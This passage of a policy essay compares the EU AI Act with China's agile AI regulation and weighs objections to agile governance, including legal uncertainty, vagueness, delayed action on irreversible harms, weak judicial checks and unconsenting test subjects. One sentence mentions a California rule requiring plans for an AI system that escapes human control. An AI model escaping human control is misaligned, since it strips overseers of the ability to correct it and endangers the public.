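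The EU moved more slowly than China. According to a legal note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the European Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021. The final law is dated June 2024. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and the duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, applied only from August 2025, two years after China's generative AI measures took effect. The EU was slower partly because the Commission chose binding law, and the same note lists some companies' demand for legal certainty among the reasons for that choice.

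The Act also covers much more. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It imposes disclosure duties on chatbots and similar systems, and no new duties on most other uses. It binds public authorities as well as companies. China's generative AI measures apply to services for the public and concentrate on content, so the Act, though slower, may be more useful to a job applicant whom an algorithm has rejected.

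The Act is also sometimes less burdensome than the model law would be. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems and need no permit, whereas the model law would require a permit for any product on its negative list.

#### Changing the Act

Changing the main text of the EU's AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission can make some changes more quickly, unless Parliament or the Council blocks them. It can add or remove high-risk uses within the areas the Act lists, and adjust the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It must also consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need amending. China's internet regulator can revise its own rules, alone or with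 other departments, without a legislature's approval.

Detailed requirements come from technical standards and codes. Nearly 1,000 participants helped write the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Such a code is quicker to revise than a law and draws on those it governs, which is close to Xue's idea of regulators and firms working on risks together. It also carries a similar danger, because large technology companies may capture standard-setting, according to criticism reported in the University of Turku's account.

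In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The main change was to delay the high-risk requirements, because the standards that explain how to meet them would not be ready. The proposal moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March. Both restored some duties the Commission had wanted to drop and added a ban on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented. Negotiations on a joint text followed. *AI Regulation in China, the US, and the EU* (2026), which appeared a day after the original deadline, calls that deadline the date "initially announced", which suggests that the delay had gone through.

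The EU has been changing its law before all of it has applied, much as China rewrote its generative AI measures before they took effect. The EU took longer than China and argued in public, and its legislators added a protection as well as relieving firms. The delay hurt companies that had prepared for the first date. *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026) finds that applying the Act in stages softens the shock but adds to uncertainty about compliance. It advises China to borrow individual tools, including staged application and sandboxes, instead of copying the whole law.

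#### Sandboxes, enforcement and courts

The Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, and the original deadline was also August 2026. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but must still compensate anyone it harms. China's trials have been more local and industry-specific. Luo and Hong's *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI* notes that Chinese research on sandboxes has concentrated on financial technology, and proposes a sandbox for generative AI.

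Penalties under the Act are much larger than those in China's AI measures. The fine for a banned use can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the Act, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warn that these authorities may interpret the same duty differently. Chinese agencies can suspend a service or impose penalties under older cybersecurity and data laws. They also run campaigns against particular abuses, and local regulators have acted against services that failed to register.

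The EU and China differ most in what courts can do about a rule. In the EU, a company can challenge a fine, and the Court of Justice can annul an act of the Commission or strike down any part of the AI Act that violates fundamental rights. In China, a company can sue an agency over a particular decision, and the judge may examine the lowest-ranking official documents behind it. But the judge cannot annul a departmental rule, and China has issued its main AI measures as departmental rules. Courts therefore do little to deter an agency from revising such a rule quickly but badly.

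## What are the objections to agility as a regulatory ideal?

### Unpredictable regulators

A company that spends two years building a product needs some idea of what the law will require when the product is ready. The more freely a regulator changes its requirements, the harder they are to predict. Liu Quan, a law scholar at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, raises this problem of legal certainty in discussing inclusive and prudential regulation, which he otherwise supports. He wrote in 2022, a year before Chen and Xu Wei published their article on agile supervision, so he was not responding to them.

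Liu sees problems mainly in enforcement. "Inclusive and prudential" is an open-ended phrase, so two officials who apply it to the same offence can reach opposite decisions. The policy also requires officials to treat industries differently according to type and stage of development, so a firm can't safely predict its own treatment from how another firm was treated.

In one of his cases, officials in the city of Jinan fined a ride-hailing driver 20,000 yuan for running a taxi service without a permit. In 2017 an appeal court agreed that the driver had broken the rules but cancelled the fine, reasoning that judges should weigh public feeling as well as existing law when a new service meets a real need. The decision seems fair, but nobody could have predicted it by reading the rules. By then, national rules required separate permits for the platform, the driver and the car, and some cities had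 added conditions about drivers' education and household registration. Many drivers carried on without the permits. Drivers usually can't ask the regulator what it intends to enforce, as a large platform can.

In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), Angela Huyue Zhang describes a far larger swing in regulation. For years regulators had left China's internet companies largely alone. Then in late 2020 they made Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, cancel what would have been the world's largest share offering, 48 hours before it was due. Within a year the antitrust authority had fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a total of $3.3 billion, and the internet regulator had begun investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York.

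Zhang explains the swing by how information moves through China's hierarchy. Top leaders hold the power but know little about any one industry. Regulators know more, but while the leaders favour growth, they avoid tough action and pass on little bad news. Firms lobby for leniency, and censorship mutes complaints from the public. The leaders step in once a problem has become a crisis, and agencies at every level then enforce the rules aggressively.

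Despite the title of her article, this is not agility in Xue's sense. He recommends acting early and correcting the rule later. A regulator that had done so would have had less to correct in 2020, so the episode counts against Chinese practice more than against the ideal. But it could happen again. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that trigger-based regulation, which the current national plan adopts, often delays broad intervention until problems are highly visible and politically salient, and warns that sharp swings can scare investors.

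A slow, comprehensive law does not remove uncertainty either. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) use the EU AI Act to show why in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*. Legislators write general duties, regulators and standards bodies turn these into more specific requirements, and engineers turn the requirements into software and tests. Each step leaves room for disagreement. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and somebody has to decide what that means for a program that ranks job applicants. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that nobody can settle all such questions beforehand, and that uncertainty within reasonable bounds is useful because firms, auditors and officials learn by working out the answers together. Legal certainty remains their long-term aim, but regulators who fix the details too soon may stop learning.

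This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a detailed statute would make AI law predictable, but it defends only uncertainty about what a rule means. A firm that doesn't know what "appropriate" accuracy means can run tests, hire a lawyer or ask for guidance, but it can do much less when it doesn't know whether an official will enforce the rule.

Liu's remedies address that second kind. Some local governments publish lists of offences they will forgive, and Shanxi province's 2021 list covered 81 penalties. Others give new kinds of business a one- or two-year observation period. Liu also wants officials to check new rules for legality and effects on competition, and courts to ask whether enforcement was reasonable as well as lawful. A regulator could similarly announce when it will review a rule and how much notice it will give firms of a change. Chen and Xu Wei share the premise behind such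 remedies, that law must bring agile supervision under rules. Legal certainty is a strong objection to open-ended discretion, in China or elsewhere, but a weak objection to revising rules often.

### An attitude without a method

Few people would oppose "agile" regulation, so agreeing on the word doesn't settle what regulators should do. Xue wants regulators to cooperate with firms and avoid heavy penalties, while Angela Zhang puts "agility" in the title of an article about a campaign of heavy penalties. If the word fits both approaches, officials can't use it to choose between them.

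Xue, Jia and Zhao, who support agile governance, concede both this point and the weakness of bureaucracies in the face of uncertainty. Liu helps explain that weakness. An official who tolerates a new business may take the blame if it later collapses, but few people notice a useful business that a ban prevented. Strict accountability therefore pushes officials towards inaction or overregulation. Liu also describes offices that implement a policy by issuing another document about it and respond to slogans with more slogans. Under agile governance, officials are expected to publish a rule they know to be incomplete and later admit what was wrong with it, which is risky in such an office. Liu would protect officials who make honest mistakes. National regulations on the business environment already allow this in some cases, but he finds the provision too abstract to rely on.

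Xue, Jia and Zhao propose a classification that draws on a comparison of AI industries and of other countries' experience, and it gives officials a starting point. A program that reads medical scans and one that recommends videos carry different risks, so they probably need different regulatory tools. Although a classification helps officials choose tools, it does not show when to change them, and agile regulation depends on timely change. An industry-based classification also suits general-purpose models poorly, because a hospital and a video platform may both use the same model.

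Risk classifications can also lack clear criteria. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted AI regulations in 2022 that require advance assessment of high-risk applications and impose lighter duties on the rest. According to Angela Zhang, neither explains how to identify high-risk applications, and such provisions often seem to be formalities. Sandboxes are a more developed tool, but their design isn't settled either. Lü Yue, Chen Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Agile*, compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that they differed on matters as basic as legal authority and the limits of the relaxed rules.

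The vagueness of agility as an ideal can be fixed. Proportionality is vague too, but lawyers have turned it into a series of questions. Liu would have regulators ask what they are trying to achieve, whether a measure would help, whether an equally effective one would burden firms less, and whether the benefits justify the burden. Agile governance needs similar questions about when and why to revise a rule. Until its supporters settle on some, the charge of vagueness applies to the ideal itself, including both the World Economic Forum's version and China's.

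### Learning too late

Liu and Xue disagree about when a regulator should start making rules. Xue would issue an incomplete rule early. Liu thinks hasty rules are likely to be bad, and advises regulators to watch a new industry and hold off while its direction is unclear, unless it crosses a safety line.

Chen's own examples show the danger of delaying regulation. China's first peer-to-peer lending platform, a website that matches small investors with borrowers, opened in 2007. Regulators tolerated the industry as it grew, and in 2018 platforms failed in large numbers and investors lost heavily. Facial recognition spread for years before a judicial interpretation and a privacy law restricted it in 2021. By then, companies had collected facial data from a great many people, who can't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password.

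In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang fears a similar delay with AI. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. The 2023 generative AI measures exclude industrial uses, experiments and research. The founder of Baidu counted 238 large language models in China in January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. Lawyers told Zhang that even for public services, officials had begun to let many firms register instead of getting a licence. The security assessments dealt mostly with content, and some leading models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities.

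Zhang expects the state to act forcefully once a crisis arrives, as it did over Covid-19 and the property market. But in a summary of the article, she warns that the harm could be irreversible by the time it is plain to top policymakers.

Most of this evidence shows missing precautions, not harm. Zhang also wrote in early 2024, before the labelling rules, the guideline on ethics review and the measures on AI companions. The gap in rules on the most severe harms has lasted longer. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, contrasts China with California, which requires AI companies to plan for a system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths. China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

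Waiting for a crisis is a fault of Chinese practice, and Xue's advice to act early is also an argument against it. A harder objection is that even an early and attentive regulator may be unable to learn by doing when the harm is severe or irreversible. Regulators can learn from mistakes that are common enough to notice and small enough to survive, but rare disasters give little warning.

Suppose an AI system controls part of a power grid, and each day of operation carries the same small, independent chance of a catastrophic failure. After *n* days without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the daily chance is below about 3/*n*. After 300 days, that limit is 1%, which is far too high for a power grid. Lowering it to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 days without a failure, or more than 800 years.

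*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that uncertainty is a permanent feature of complex systems, so officials should treat rules as provisional and keep the authority to change them. This argument is convincing for harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence on AI companions. It is much less helpful where the first failure does the serious damage. In those cases, regulators have to learn before the harm occurs, from laboratory tests, reports of near misses and trials that they can stop in time.

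Regulators can also begin with a strict rule and relax it as evidence comes in. Such a rule would come early and be easy to revise, but it would not be light. Xue allows heavy measures when the danger to the public is clear, but the danger of a rare disaster may not be clear until the disaster happens. The objection therefore holds, in any country, against regulating the most dangerous systems lightly by default, but not against revising rules often.

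### Discretion without outside checks

Emmie Hine, who researches the ethics and governance of new technologies, makes a more political criticism in an essay for CEPA, a policy institute. In her view, China makes rules in reaction to events. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed public anger at an exposé of food delivery work, and those on deep synthesis followed a face-swapping video that spread widely in 2019. Officials enforce the rules unevenly, but companies understand that this could change. Hine calls the growing body of laws a "hammer" for use against future threats to stability, including threats to the Communist Party's control. She cites as a precedent the crackdown that began in 2020, when the authorities used a 2008 antitrust law that, by her account, they had not enforced before.

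If she is right, leniency has a drawback for the firms that receive it. A company that knows officials have overlooked its breaches will hesitate to challenge those officials, in court or in public. Yet agile governance depends on the same company telling the regulator frankly where the rules fail.

Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, think accounts centred on party control leave out too much, and they consider an article by Hine and Luciano Floridi oversimplified. (They work at British universities and are not the Chen and Xu who wrote on agile supervision.) Their main example is the limits on children's screen time, which many parents wanted. In 2021 ByteDance moved verified users under 14 on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, into a youth mode that limits them to 40 minutes a day and shuts them out from 10 pm to 6 am. Technology companies and universities also helped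 to draft a standard for children's apps. Even official vocabulary reflects commercial interests, since regulators use the term "deep synthesis", which is more neutral than "deepfake" and suits the companies selling the technology.

This is good evidence that the state does not shape the rules alone, but much weaker evidence that anyone outside the state can stop it, which is what Hine doubts. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu studied child protection and online content, left politically sensitive fields for separate research, and declined to judge whether the Chinese model is good.

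One of Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu's cases also supports the other side. In February 2024 a popular video blogger pretended to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. The police penalised her for spreading rumours, and all the major platforms banned her permanently, ending an income estimated in the press at 20 million yuan or more a year. Chen and Xu present the case as proof of a strong social and commercial norm against falsehood, which platforms often enforce more strictly than the law requires. But the punishment was severe for a trivial lie, and public support for it doesn't replace an independent body with the power to reduce it.

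Party control and weak courts are features of China's political system, and an agile regulator elsewhere could operate without them. Hine herself points out that the EU cannot fall back on extrajudicial action. The more modest objection outside China is that agility requires officials to make more decisions, faster and in closer contact with firms, so a country that adopts it needs stronger review than it had before. Liu warns that regulators and firms work so closely in sandboxes that the firms may capture the regulator, and he wants an independent body to assess the results.

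### People as test subjects

An independent assessor would still judge the trial only after it had taken place, and the people exposed to it may never have agreed to take part. *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving* raises this objection about self-driving cars and criticizes adaptive governance for neglecting ethics.

Researchers who test a drug normally have to explain the risks to patients, obtain their consent, let them withdraw and submit the plan to an ethics committee. By contrast, a pedestrian who crosses a test route may not know that the car is being tested, and can avoid it only by keeping off the street. This problem arises in any country, because a regulator that revises its rules in the light of experience can do so only after some people have been exposed to the technology.

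Defenders of sandboxes can reply that every new technology experiments on the public, and that a supervised trial exposes fewer people and produces better evidence than an unsupervised launch. That is probably true, but it addresses the total amount of harm, whereas the objection is about who bears the risk and whether they had any say. Similarly, medical researchers may not skip consent just because a trial will save lives later.

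Nobody can collect consent from everyone on a public road, so regulators need substitutes. One is participation, which *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving* and Xu recommend. Xu also includes the protection of rights in experimentalist governance, so experimental approaches need not neglect ethics. The EU AI Act normally requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of listed high-risk systems outside a sandbox. That helps a job applicant whom a company asks to try a new screening program, but not a passer-by.

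Participation, even a majority vote, doesn't settle what a trial's organisers owe to the people it affects badly. Most residents near a test route might welcome a trial that frightens a blind neighbour, who relies on traffic behaving as it usually does. The organisers could at least announce where and when the cars will run, give residents a way to report dangers and potentially halt the trial, and compensate anyone the cars injure without making the victim prove whose software was at fault.
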